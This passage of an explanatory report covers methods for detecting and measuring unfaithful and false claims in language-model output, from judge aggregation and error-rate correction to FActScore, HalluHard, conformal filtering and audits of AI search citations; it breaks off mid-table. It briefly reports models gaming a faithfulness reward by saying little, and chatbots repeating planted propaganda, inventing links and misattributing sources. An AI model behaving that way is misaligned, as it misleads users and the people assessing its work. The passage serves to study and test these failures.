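In a test of this, five openly available models judged each sentence in four collections. Their verdicts were combined by taking either the lowest (the strict rule) or the average, and each result was compared with the human label. On two of the collections, the average matched the human labels better for all five judges. In HaluEval, for example, the largest judge's correlation with the human labels was 0.47 using the average and 0.39 using the strict rule. On the other two collections, the average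 did better for only three of the five judges.

Errors by the judges could produce the same pattern, because one false alarm changes the lowest verdict much more than it changes the average. Zhang and colleagues therefore checked 492 sentences by hand and calculated how many errors the comparison could tolerate. All five judges stayed within the limit, although the weakest was wrong on 29 percent of sentences in one collection.

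Some of the labels people gave are wrong. The most direct evidence comes from summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which all five judges rejected at least one sentence. These made up 2 to 40 percent of the summaries labelled faithful, depending on the collection. An annotator reread 78 of the rejected sentences and agreed that 61 were unfaithful. The sample is small, and this way of choosing cases favours sentences with clear errors.

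A sentence's label also seems able to miss an unsupported claim within it, much as a summary's label can miss an unsupported sentence. Zhang and colleagues had the judges check the claims inside sentences from two further collections, where people had labelled each sentence. For every judge, the average again matched the human labels better than the strict rule did.

Such labels penalise careful detectors. Suppose annotators label 100 summaries faithful but overlook an error in ten of them. A perfect detector would flag those ten, and the test would record a false-alarm rate of 10 percent. A detector that overlooked the same errors would get a perfect score on this part of the test. Test creators can reduce the problem by having annotators label each claim separately and letting a program apply the strict rule.

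### From flags to an error rate

Even when the labels are correct, a fairly accurate detector can give misleading results if most texts are faithful. Suppose a model has written 1,000 summaries, 5 percent of them unfaithful, and a detector correctly classifies 80 percent of the unfaithful ones and 80 percent of the faithful ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful | 40 | 10 | 50 |
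| Faithful | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| Total | 230 | 770 | 1,000 |

The detector flags 230 summaries, but only 40 of these are unfaithful. Someone who treated every flag as correct would conclude that the model writes unfaithful summaries 23 percent of the time, more than four times the true rate. The detector is still useful for deciding what to read first, because 17 percent of the summaries it flags are unfaithful, compared with 1.3 percent of those it passes.

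The true rate can be recovered from the observed one if the detector's accuracy is known. Sensitivity is the share of unfaithful texts that the detector flags, and specificity is the share of faithful texts that it passes. The flags come from both kinds of text:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

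In the example, this is (0.23 + 0.80 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.80 − 1), or 0.03 ÷ 0.60, which is 5 percent.

The correction is very sensitive to errors in its inputs. With the same 230 flags, the estimated true rate would be 8.1 percent if the specificity were 82 percent, and 1.7 percent if it were 78 percent. Even if the sensitivity and specificity were known exactly, chance variation in a sample of 1,000 summaries would leave a 95 percent margin of error of about 4 percentage points either side of the 5 percent estimate.

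The accuracy figures must also come from texts like the ones being tested. FaithJudge's results on FaithBench work out to 81 percent sensitivity and 87 percent specificity, but FaithBench consists of hard cases, so both figures would probably be higher on ordinary summaries. Instead of relying on published figures, a user can hand-check random samples of the flagged and passed texts, then weight the error rate in each group by the group's size.

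### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara applies its own detector to summaries from many language models and publishes the results as a leaderboard. In the version launched in November 2025, each model summarises more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens, on subjects that include law, medicine, finance and sport. Vectara prompts the model to use only the passage, infer nothing and keep the summary within 20 percent of the original length. The commercial version of HHEM then scores each summary from 0 to 1. The published hallucination rate is the percentage of summaries that score below 0.5, excluding articles the model declined to summarise.

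Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3 percent. Several models known for reasoning had much higher rates. Gemini-3-Pro's was 13.6 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10 percent. Rates were higher for longer and more technical articles. Newer models have since replaced most of these, so these figures from late 2025 are not a guide to which model to use now.

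A vendor made these measurements with a detector it sells, on articles it doesn't publish. Keeping the articles private makes it harder for developers to train on the test, but prevents outsiders from checking the labels. The announcement gives no sensitivity or specificity for the detector on these articles, so readers can't apply the correction above.

The lowest score still limits how many false alarms HHEM can have raised. If it flagged only 3.3 percent of one model's summaries, it can't have wrongly flagged many faithful ones, so its specificity (the share of faithful summaries it passes) must be at least about 97 percent for that model. It may also have missed errors. If it caught only half of the unfaithful summaries and raised no false alarms, the true rate of unfaithful summaries would be 6.6 percent.

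### Do reasoning models depart from sources more often?

The gap between reasoning models and others had already appeared on the older leaderboard. Vectara's *Why does DeepSeek R1 hallucinate so much* gives a hallucination rate of 14.3 percent for DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, and 3.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't.

General inaccuracy in the detector can't explain such a gap. If the detector is equally accurate on both models' summaries, the formula for the observed rate implies:

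observed gap = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true gap

The factor in brackets is never more than 1, so if HHEM's errors affect both models equally, the observed gap of 10.4 points understates the true difference. There could be no true difference only if HHEM made different errors on the two models, for example by raising false alarms about 10 points more often on R1's summaries.

Models differ in what they add to a source. A model that reasons before answering might state more inferences and more background, which FaithBench's annotators would often have graded as benign. A strict detector would flag these additions, while a lenient one would pass them. Vectara's current prompt forbids inference, so flagging them follows its rules, but a reader who saw only the hallucination rate might assume the model had invented facts.

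Results from FaithJudge don't show the same pattern. *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists lower rates for two models that reason before answering (6.7 percent for Gemini-2.5-Pro and 9.8 percent for R1-0528, a later version of R1) than for two that don't (11.9 percent for GPT-4.1 and 15.9 percent for GPT-4o). The models, articles and tasks all differ from Vectara's, so this isn't a clean test of the detector. FaithJudge's tendency to pass benign additions could also favour reasoning models. However, Plushcap's *DeepSeek R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek V3*, a third-party summary of an earlier Vectara post, reports that the gap between R1 and V3 also appeared with a grading method from Google, and that many of R1's errors were borderline.

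The original R1 probably departed from its sources more often than V3, at least under a strict definition. The evidence that reasoning makes models less faithful in general is much weaker, because reasoning models rank differently on different tests. A better experiment would compare summaries from one model with reasoning switched on and off, using annotators who didn't know which was which, and count benign additions separately.

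### Finding omissions

A model can get a good score from a detector by saying very little, as Pham and colleagues found when they used such a score as a training reward. Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed (2026) report in *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* that simple constraints such as length limits reduced unfaithfulness by up to 30 percent. Some of that reduction may have come from leaving out content that readers needed.

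To find omissions, the checker has to start from the source, listing its claims and marking the ones the intended reader needs before reading the output. A checker who reads a fluent summary first may assume that whatever it leaves out was unimportant. The checker then asks whether the output entails each claim on the list. Software can do this step by running an ordinary detector in reverse, as when checking an edit for losses. A question-answering check can also run in this direction, with questions generated from the source and answered from the output.

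Suppose a corrected summary of the Mill Bridge memo reads, "Mill Bridge opened in 1932 and carries 8,000 vehicles a day. One pier has cracks, which are probably superficial." The memo supports every claim, so the summary is fully faithful. The source list might contain five claims: the opening date, the traffic, the existence of the cracks, the engineer's view that they are probably superficial, and the fact that nobody has inspected the base of the pier. The summary covers four of the five, or 80 percent. But the missing claim may matter most to someone deciding whether to close the bridge.

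A simple percentage gives the opening date the same weight as the missing inspection, so the checker should report missing essential claims individually. A summary of a patient's hospital notes could contain nothing false and still be dangerous because it leaves out a penicillin allergy. A combined score for additions and omissions could hide this, since forty accurate statements about the patient's history would outweigh the missing one.

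Deciding what is essential takes judgement and depends on the reader. An accountant forecasting tolls might need the traffic figure but not the details of the cracks. If a model draws up the list, it should be a model other than the one that wrote the summary, because a model that overlooked the uninspected pier once may well overlook it again. For documents of the same kind, such as inspection reports or discharge notes, the people who use them can draw up a fixed list in advance. The checker can look for each item in the source and then in the summary.

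## Checking claims against outside knowledge

The Mill Bridge memo gives the wrong opening date, 1932. A checker can't discover this by comparing a summary with the memo, and needs evidence from outside it. A checker also needs outside evidence when a model answers from stored knowledge, because there is no document to compare the answer with. In both cases the checker has to find the evidence before judging the claim.

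### From a claim to a verdict

The checker first sets aside opinions, which have no factual answer, and claims too obvious to be worth a search, such as "Mill Bridge is a bridge". The claims to check first are the ones readers will act on and the ones models often get wrong, such as details about little-known people and places.

Next, the checker writes a query that doesn't contain the expected answer. "When did Mill Bridge open?" can return pages with any opening date, whereas "Mill Bridge opened 1932" favours pages that mention 1932. The query also needs to name the town or river, because there may be several Mill Bridges.

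The checker then opens the pages and reads the relevant passages, preferring original records to later accounts. Suppose three websites give 1932 as the year the bridge opened, while a newspaper from 1934 describes the opening ceremony. Most of these sources support 1932, but the three websites may all have copied the engineer's memo.

Sources that copy one another provide much weaker evidence than independent sources. Suppose a source is nine times as likely to give 1932 if that date is right as if it is wrong. Starting from even odds, three independent sources that give 1932 would raise the odds in its favour to 9 × 9 × 9, or 729 to 1. Three copies of one source would raise them only to 9 to 1, which a newspaper report of the ceremony could easily outweigh.

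The verdict should be "supported", "contradicted" or "undecided". The checker needs "undecided" because a failed search doesn't show that a claim is false. For example, there may be no public record of a bridge's daily traffic. Many published tests have only two verdicts, so they treat a claim without evidence like a claim that the evidence contradicts.

### FActScore

Most later systems build on the method in *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023). The researchers had three systems write biographies of 183 people who had Wikipedia pages. Annotators split each biography into claims, and other annotators checked every claim against English Wikipedia. A system's score is the share of claims that Wikipedia supports, averaged over its biographies, excluding refusals.

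InstructGPT scored 42.5 percent, ChatGPT 58.3 percent and Perplexity, which used a search engine, 71.5 percent. ChatGPT's score fell from 80 percent to 16 percent as the people became more obscure, and all three systems made more errors later in a biography than at the start. These systems are now old, but their pattern of errors is still useful for deciding what to check first.

The score rests on three assumptions: that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025) restates them. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they fit these assumptions reasonably well, though not always. One Wikipedia article credited a film with several awards for its debut director, while a table showed only one.

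Min and colleagues examined 30 of Perplexity's unsupported claims to see what "not supported" covered. Thirteen contradicted a particular sentence in Wikipedia. Seven were missing from pages that should have mentioned them if they were true. Five were subjective, such as praise copied from a journalist, and three were annotator mistakes. The other two were an irrelevant claim and the one about the film awards.

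Irrelevant claims also lower the score. Excluding them would raise Perplexity's score to about 85 percent and ChatGPT's to about 65 percent, so irrelevant claims account for much of Perplexity's shortfall.

Human checking cost $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also tried using a model as the checker. When they showed ChatGPT its own claims without evidence and asked "True or False?", it accepted 90.1 percent of them, although people had found only 58.3 percent supported. It must therefore have accepted at least three-quarters of the claims that people had not marked as supported. When the checker also received passages from Wikipedia, the share it accepted fell to 65.1 percent.

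The best automatic method for each system came within 2 percentage points of the human score. Its verdicts on individual claims can be much less accurate than that, because wrongly accepted claims can cancel out wrongly rejected ones in the score. Random verdicts would have given ChatGPT a score of 50 percent, only 8.3 points from the human figure, with half of the verdicts wrong. An automatic method can therefore be accurate enough to compare systems but unreliable for checking individual claims.

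### SAFE and the length of an answer

Wei and colleagues introduced the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE) in 2024. It checks claims against Google search results instead of Wikipedia, as Fan, Delsad and colleagues explain in *HalluHard* (2026). A model rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, then writes a search query. It uses the results to write the next query, and after five searches it decides whether the results support the claim.

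SAFE checks claims using only the snippets in search results. It may reject a true claim because the evidence is in a table or footnote further down the web page, or accept a false one because a snippet is ambiguous.

A model can raise its FActScore by writing only a few safe claims. To discourage this, Wei and colleagues combined the share of claims that are right with a measure of how many facts the answer supplies. If *S* claims are supported, *N* are not, and a good answer should contain *K* facts, then:

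precision = *S* ÷ (*S* + *N*)

recall = *S* ÷ *K*, up to a maximum of 1

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose an answer makes 30 claims, the evidence supports 24 of them, and *K* is 64. Precision is 24 ÷ 30, or 0.80, and recall is 24 ÷ 64, or 0.375. F1 is 0.60 ÷ 1.175, or about 0.51.

An answer with four supported claims out of five would also have a precision of 0.80, so precision doesn't measure how much an answer leaves out. It gives a wrong drug dose the same weight as a wrong middle name. Recall counts any supported claim towards the 64, so it doesn't show whether the 24 supported claims are the ones the reader needs.

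An answer can have a high F1 and still contain many errors. An answer with 100 claims, 64 of them supported, has a precision of 0.64, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.78. It scores much higher than the 30-claim answer, although it has 36 unsupported claims and the shorter answer has six. Precision and the number of unsupported claims are more useful measures for someone who needs to avoid errors.

The choice of *K* also has a large effect on the score. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that GPT-4 Turbo's F1 was 95.0 with *K* at 64 and 66.4 with *K* at 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision of the models tested, at 92.8 percent, but its F1 at 64 was only 73.5 because its answers contained too few supported facts. If these averages came from a single answer, its recall would be about 61 percent, or 39 of the 64 supported facts needed for full recall.

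### The FACTS suite

Many of the older tests have become too easy. GPT-5 with reasoning and web search scores 95.1 percent on SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions in which about 3 percent of the reference answers are thought to be wrong. Without web search, GPT-5 models get about 1 percent of claims wrong on LongFact, the set of prompts that Wei and colleagues wrote for SAFE.

Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) combine four harder tests in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, covering supplied documents, stored knowledge, web search and images. For the stored-knowledge test, they kept 2,104 questions that could be answered from Wikipedia but that five openly available models all got wrong. The search test has 1,884 questions, many of which need several steps, and every model uses the same search engine. The table gives the percentage accuracy of six of the models on three of the tests.

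| Model | Supplied document | Stored knowledge | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 | 83.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 | 63.9 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 | 77.7 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 57.1 | 74.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 | 30.6 | 73.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.3 | 16.0 | 67.9 |

The scores show that models can rank differently on faithfulness and factuality. GPT-5 mini answered few questions from stored knowledge but kept to supplied documents much better than o3 did. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest overall score, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was more faithful to documents. The document test is a better guide than the overall average for someone choosing a model to write summaries. The scores date from December 2025, so they don't show which model is best now.

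Accuracy also doesn't show how often a model guesses. Answering from stored knowledge, o3 got 57.0 percent of the questions right and declined 1.9 percent, while GPT-5 got 55.7 percent right and declined 13.3 percent. The scoring rule described earlier, which subtracts a point for each wrong answer, would reverse their order, giving GPT-5 about 25 out of 100 and o3 about 16.

Google built the suite, one Google model graded the stored-knowledge answers, and another ranked first, which is a reason for some caution. However, Cheng and colleagues had three people verify each reference answer, and they found that a panel of judges from three companies ranked the models in the same order.

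### HalluHard

HalluHard is closer to a real conversation. It has 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another model asks a follow-up question after each of the tested model's first two answers. The tested model has to cite sources for its factual claims.

The checker improves on SAFE by opening web pages and PDFs. After each search, a model decides whether it has enough evidence, and it stops after at most five searches. The checker's verdicts on whether sources supported the claims matched human verdicts 87.9 percent of the time, compared with 81.8 percent for SAFE. Two human annotators agreed 92.5 percent of the time. The comparison used only about 120 claims from ten answers, so the checker's lead over SAFE amounts to about seven claims.

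The best configuration tested, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, had a hallucination rate of 30.2 percent, compared with 60.0 percent without search. Search lowered the rate for GPT-5.2 with reasoning from 53.8 to 38.2 percent. But with search, Claude's rate on programming questions rose from 25.7 to 29.0 percent, and GPT-5.2's rate on legal questions from 33.5 to 35.6 percent.

These rates are higher than the share of false claims because, outside programming, a claim counts as a hallucination if its cited source doesn't support it, even if the claim is true. The questions are also deliberately hard, so the rates don't predict how often a model is wrong about everyday topics.

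In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models short questions about artworks and research papers. The models were more likely to decline to answer when the work was invented than when it was real but obscure. The researchers suggest that a model has usually learned a little about an obscure work, which makes it more likely to guess. So even if a model declines when a user tests it with a made-up name, it may still guess when it has learned too little about a real one.

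### Where to look for evidence

A checker can search the open web, a fixed reference collection such as a saved copy of Wikipedia, or a knowledge graph. A knowledge graph stores facts as links between things. For example, it might link "Mill Bridge" to "1934" through the relation "opened in".

| | Open web | Fixed collection | Knowledge graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coverage** | Widest, including local and specialist pages | Only the topics in the collection | Only facts that fit its set of relations |
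| **Freshness** | Can include today's news | As old as the saved copy | Depends on when someone last updated each entry |
| **Typical errors** | False or copied pages, and results that change between searches | True claims rejected because the collection omits them | Missing or wrong entries, and claims matched to the wrong person or place |

For well-documented topics, a fixed collection of documents can give nearly the same results as the web. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced SAFE's Google searches with searches of Wikipedia. The two versions' counts correlated at 0.93 for supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported claims. The lower figure may partly reflect true claims that Wikipedia doesn't mention. A fixed collection also makes a test repeatable, because every model's claims are checked against the same evidence.

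A knowledge graph is well suited to precise questions that take several steps to answer. For example, software can find the earliest film written by the creator of *The Sopranos* by following the link from the series to its creator, listing the creator's films and sorting them by date. Cheng and colleagues used Google's knowledge graph to write such questions, but still had people confirm that each answer was correct, the only one possible and unlikely to change.

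Many claims in a text don't fit into a graph. "The cracks are probably superficial" contains a judgement and a degree of confidence, and a standard entry can't record either. When a claim has no entry, the verdict should be "undecided", because no graph contains every fact.

A model can also check the graph. Software turns an entry into a sentence, such as "Mill Bridge opened in 1934", and the model judges whether it is true, with or without retrieved evidence. Relying on the model's stored knowledge alone is risky, since ChatGPT accepted most of the unsupported claims in its own biographies when it had no evidence. Agreement between the model and the graph may also be weak evidence that an entry is correct. If the graph's editors and the model's developers both relied on Wikipedia, an error there could appear in both the graph and the model's answer.

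### Asking the model again

Some checks look for signs that the model is unsure, without using any evidence. The simplest is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and see whether the answers agree. A model that is guessing will often give different answers.

Different wording can look like disagreement. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, deals with this by first grouping the answers that entail each other. "1934" and "It opened in 1934" go into one group. If *p* is the share of the answers in each group, then:

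semantic entropy = −(sum over the groups of *p* × log *p*)

Suppose we ask a model ten times what year Mill Bridge opened, and five answers mean 1934, three mean 1932 and two mean 1951. With natural logarithms, the entropy is about 1.03. If all ten answers mean the same year, the entropy is zero.

Long texts are harder to test this way because each sentence depends on the ones before it. A model that gets a person's profession wrong at the start of a biography will tend to invent a career to match. Several biographies may repeat the same mistake and so look consistent.

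Fan, Duan and Xu (2026), in *IUQ* (interrogative uncertainty quantification), try to break this dependence by questioning the model about its own claims. The model writes five versions of a text and splits them into claims. It then writes up to three questions about each claim and answers them in a new session, where it can't see the text. In the paper's example, a model that had confidently stated the wrong profession for a historical figure gave inconsistent answers when asked about the profession alone.

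The method combines how many of the five texts support a claim with how far the separate answers contradict that claim and the ones before it. A contradiction also lowers confidence in later claims, but has less effect on those further away. The formula seems to contain a misprint, because it assigns less uncertainty to a claim when fewer texts support it.

The researchers tested IUQ on six models, using 50 people from the FActScore collection and 50 topics from LongFact. They measured how often a method ranks a correct claim above an incorrect one, where guessing would give 0.5.

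| Method | Biographies | LongFact topics |
|---|---|---|
| Highest uncertainty about any token in the claim | 0.638 | 0.543 |
| Agreement among the five texts | 0.833 | 0.723 |
| Agreement, using a network of claims and texts | 0.841 | 0.714 |
| IUQ | 0.864 | 0.740 |

Most of the benefit comes from comparing several texts, and the questions add a little more. For GPT-4o, the strongest model in the test, IUQ did no better on biographies than the network method (0.748 and 0.749). IUQ also takes a lot of computation. Checking 235 biographies written by GPT-4o took 31,299 short answers, or about 133 per biography.

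### Errors that a model repeats

None of these checks can find an error that the model makes every time. Suppose the training texts included many pages that had copied the wrong date from the engineer's memo. The model gives 1932 all ten times it is asked, so the semantic entropy is zero. It gives 1932 again when IUQ queries the date in a new session, so every check assigns high confidence to the false date.

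Asking a model the same question more times doesn't help find false claims that it repeats consistently. If 20 of a text's 100 claims are false and the model repeats 12 of them consistently, a perfect test for disagreement will find at most eight. A different model may catch some of the other 12, but it may have learned the same mistakes from the same pages.

Checks that compare a model's repeated answers can also reject true claims. A model that has seen the right date only once might give it in two answers out of ten. Disagreement between answers is therefore best used to decide which claims to look up first. Claims with serious consequences need evidence even when the answers agree.

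### Conformal filtering

Filtering claims by uncertainty score requires a cutoff between those to keep and those to remove. Conformal filtering, which Mohri and Hashimoto applied to language models in 2024, uses answers that people have already checked to set the cutoff for a developer's target, such as at least 90 percent of filtered answers containing no false claims.

The developer collects answers to, say, 99 questions, splits them into claims and gives each claim a confidence score from 0 to 1. People then mark the false claims. The cut-off for each answer is the highest score of any false claim in it, or zero if there are none. Removing every claim at or below the cut-off would leave only true ones.

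The developer sorts the 99 cut-offs from lowest to highest and takes the one in position *k*, where *n* is the number of answers and *α* is the permitted share of answers with an error:

*k* = (*n* + 1) × (1 − *α*), rounded up

Here *k* is 100 × 0.9, or 90. The software then removes every claim in a new answer that scores at or below the 90th cut-off. If the new answer comes from the same source as the other 99, its own cut-off is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order. It therefore has at least a 90 percent chance of being at or below the 90th, in which case the software removes every false claim.

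The method needs no assumption about how good the confidence scores are, but the guarantee has other conditions:

- The new questions must resemble the ones used to set the line. If the developer used questions about famous people and users ask about obscure ones, the guarantee no longer applies.
- The model, the claim splitter and the scoring method must stay the same, so a model update means repeating the procedure.
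- The human labels must be right. If people checked the claims against Wikipedia, the guarantee concerns support in Wikipedia and inherits its errors.

Even when these conditions hold, the guarantee covers only the average across all questions. Suppose five questions in six concern famous people and the rest concern obscure people. If 98 percent of the answers about famous people are free of errors after filtering, but only half of those about obscure people are, the overall rate is still 90 percent. A user asking about an obscure person would have little reason to trust the answer. The developer could set a separate threshold for each group, but would need enough checked answers in each.

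The guarantee also holds if the software removes everything. Suppose 15 of the 99 answers contain a falsehood that the model repeats consistently, giving it a confidence score of 1. The 90th cut-off is then also 1, and since no claim can score higher, the software returns empty answers, which contain no errors but are useless. Better scores let the filter keep more of the text. In the tests by Fan, Duan and Xu, the agreement score from Mohri and Hashimoto's work averaged 0.713 on biographies, well below the 0.864 for IUQ.

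### Planted and copied evidence

A system that searches the web can find pages written to mislead it. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes Pravda, a Moscow-based network that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, says the network aims to influence chatbots more than human readers. Such outlets increasingly imitate legitimate media, as Lawfare notes, so a professional appearance is weak evidence of reliability.

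Planted pages are especially effective when nobody else has written about the topic. People will soon publish corrections to a false story about a major election, but they may not correct one about a small town's water supply. A search will then return only the pages that spread the story, and a checker that counts sources will rate it as well supported.

Pages written by language models can create a similar problem even when nobody intends to deceive. Suppose a model invents an opening date for Mill Bridge and a travel website publishes it. Other sites copy the date, and a checker later finds four pages that agree. The checker has to ask how each page's writer could have known the date. If none of the pages cites a record, all four together may be no stronger evidence than one.

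In an early audit in June 2024, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 19 planted false narratives (Sankaran, 2024, *Top AI chatbots are beginning to spew Russian propaganda, report warns*). About a third of the answers repeated these narratives, and some cited fake local newspapers. One of the three types of prompt explicitly asked for disinformation, so the figure includes both false stories repeated by mistake and disinformation written on request.

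### The NPR and NewsGuard test

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a more recent test with NewsGuard that used 15 false narratives spread by Russia, China, Iran or their allies since December 2025. The researchers wrote two questions about each narrative, one neutral and one that assumed it was true. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

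In mid-July, they put the questions to six chatbots with web access: ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude. They also collected results from four search engines and the AI summaries that three of those engines display above their links. An answer counted as a successful debunking if it challenged the story at the start, analysed the premise or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. An answer that did only some of these counted as muddled, and one that did none counted as a complete failure.

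On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. All six chatbots rejected the premise of the monastery question. The AI summaries also debunked most of the stories, but less often than the chatbots did. Google's summaries debunked them most of the time. Bing's failed more often than they succeeded, and they appeared for fewer than half of the questions.

When comparing the chatbots and AI summaries with search engines, NPR counted an answer as a failure only if it didn't challenge the false story at all. A search engine failed if every relevant link on its first page repeated the falsehood. By this measure, the chatbots failed less often than the search engines, and the AI summaries failed more often. The rule favored the search engines, because one accurate link was enough to pass even if most readers would have clicked on another. This makes the chatbots'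 advantage more convincing than it would be under a stricter rule, and the summaries' disadvantage less convincing.

The test had only 30 questions, so a chatbot that scored 75 percent would have a margin of error of about 15 points either way, and more in practice because the questions came in pairs. The differences between individual chatbots may therefore be due to chance. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers offered useful context and links. If such questions are rare, the results are less relevant to ordinary searches, but false stories are still the right material for testing how a system handles bad evidence.

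A report by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, found state-aligned propaganda in 57 percent of chatbot responses, according to AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026). But a response can cite a propaganda site without endorsing its claims, and one that does so to explain where a false story began may be a good one. In the NPR test, the AI tools cited state-aligned sites about as often as the search engines linked to them. Claude's failed answers cited these sites more often than its successful ones, though, which suggests that the sites sometimes influenced the verdict.

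Where a warning appears also matters. According to one false story, thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally. Meta AI attributed the story to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. A Russian campaign had circulated a video imitating the magazine. Meta AI mentioned that it could find no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph and at the end. A claim-by-claim score would give credit for the warning, although a reader who stopped before the sixth paragraph would have come away believing the story.

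Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert interviewed by NPR, recommends asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again after its first answer. This can bring in new sources, which repeated sampling without evidence cannot do. He also found cases where the only correction of a false story was in Turkish, so searching in another language can help. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, found in a working paper that AI tools make more mistakes when reliable sources are scarce and questionable ones are plentiful. If a second search still finds only pages that repeat a story without showing where it came from, the verdict should be "undecided".

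## Checking citations

A model that answers from retrieved documents can attach a link to each claim, which saves the checker a search if the link is good. Suppose a system answers that Mill Bridge opened in 1934, carries 8,000 vehicles a day and has cracks in one pier. It links the date to a county history and the traffic figure to the engineer's memo, and gives no source for the cracks. A checker can apply four tests:

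1. **The page exists.** Both links should open the documents they name. Some links lead to an error page or only to a publisher's home page.
2. **The page supports the claim.** The memo has to entail the figure of 8,000 vehicles a day. This is citation support.
3. **Every claim that needs a citation has one.** The claim about the cracks fails this test, even though it is true.
4. **The model relied on the page.** The system may have produced the figure of 8,000 from stored knowledge and then linked to the memo because the same number appears there. This is citation reliance.

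A reader can check existence, support and coverage from the answer and the linked pages. Checking reliance requires an experiment on the system, because the answer looks the same whether or not the model used the memo.

Researchers usually measure support and coverage with two ratios:

citation precision = citations that support their claim ÷ all citations

citation recall = claims with a supporting citation ÷ claims that need one

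The Mill Bridge answer has a precision of 2 ÷ 2, or 100 percent, and a recall of 2 ÷ 3, or 67 percent. A system can easily inflate its precision by adding citations nobody needs. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks how long Gabby is in a coma in *The Choice*. The answer has five citations attached to the words "novel" and "the choice", but none attached to "three months", which is what the user wanted to know.

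### Audits of deployed systems

In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested whether eight AI search tools could identify and link to news articles. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reported the results that March. The researchers took excerpts from ten articles by each of 20 publishers and asked each tool for the headline, publisher, date and web address, a total of 1,600 queries. They chose excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article in the first three results.

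Overall, the tools were wrong more often than right. Government Technology reports error rates of 37 percent for Perplexity, 67 percent for ChatGPT Search and 94 percent for Grok 3. DeepSeek credited the wrong source for 115 of its 200 excerpts. Grok 3 gave links that led to error pages in 154 of its 200 answers, and it often invented a link even when it had identified the article correctly. A dead link doesn't prove that the article doesn't exist, so a checker should search for the title before rejecting the claim.

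These tools are now old, and the researchers ran each query only once. The test also provides little evidence about whether cited sources support the claims attached to them, because the tools had to find the source of a text instead of making claims about a subject.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran a test with the BBC closer to ordinary use. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Journalists from the broadcasters rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing and other qualities, recording no issues, some issues or significant issues for each quality.

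They found significant sourcing problems in 31 percent of answers and significant accuracy problems in 20 percent. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72 percent of its answers, compared with 24 percent for ChatGPT and 15 percent each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the average would be 18 percent. Gemini gave no link to any specific page in 42 percent of its answers. In 54 percent, it made sourcing claims that were wrong or unverifiable, such as attributing a statement to Radio France while linking to a video from *The Telegraph*.

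The wording of the questions may have contributed to this. Each began by asking the assistant to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, and the EBU suggests that Gemini may have complied by naming the broadcaster without linking to it. The raters also worked for publishers with an interest in how assistants treat their material. Still, many of the failures are clear. Perplexity listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT in an answer about the Gulf of Mexico's name, including a 2012 article about mumps. Another of its answers treated a Georgian broadcaster's lack of coverage of an event as a denial that the event had happened.

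In a larger study, *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) submitted 55,393 trending queries to Google between 13 March and 21 April 2026. AI Overviews, the summaries that Google displays above its search results, appeared for 13.7 percent of these queries. Software split the summaries into 98,020 claims, compared them with the text of the cited pages and classed 11.0 percent as unsupported. The cited pages contradicted or conflicted with 4.1 percent of all claims and didn't address another 7.0 percent.

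The 7.0 percent may include some claims that the pages did support. The researchers excluded pages on sites such as Reddit, YouTube and Facebook, and for a few paywalled pages they could read only the visible part. Better sources alone would not solve the problem, since Xu and colleagues found that a source's credibility had little to do with whether the summary's claims matched it.

### Why the rates differ

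A second audit of AI Overviews produced much higher figures. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes an analysis of 4,326 searches that the AI start-up Oumi carried out for the *New York Times*. With Google's Gemini 3 model, 91 percent of the answers were correct, but a reader could not verify 56 percent of the correct ones from the linked pages. With the earlier Gemini 2, 85 percent were correct, and 37 percent of those were unverifiable. Google says the study has "serious holes".

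The audits measured different things:

| Audit | What it graded | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tow Center, in Columbia Journalism Review | The source given for an excerpt | Wrong information about the article | 37 to 94%, by tool |
| EBU | A whole answer | A significant sourcing problem, including no source | 31% |
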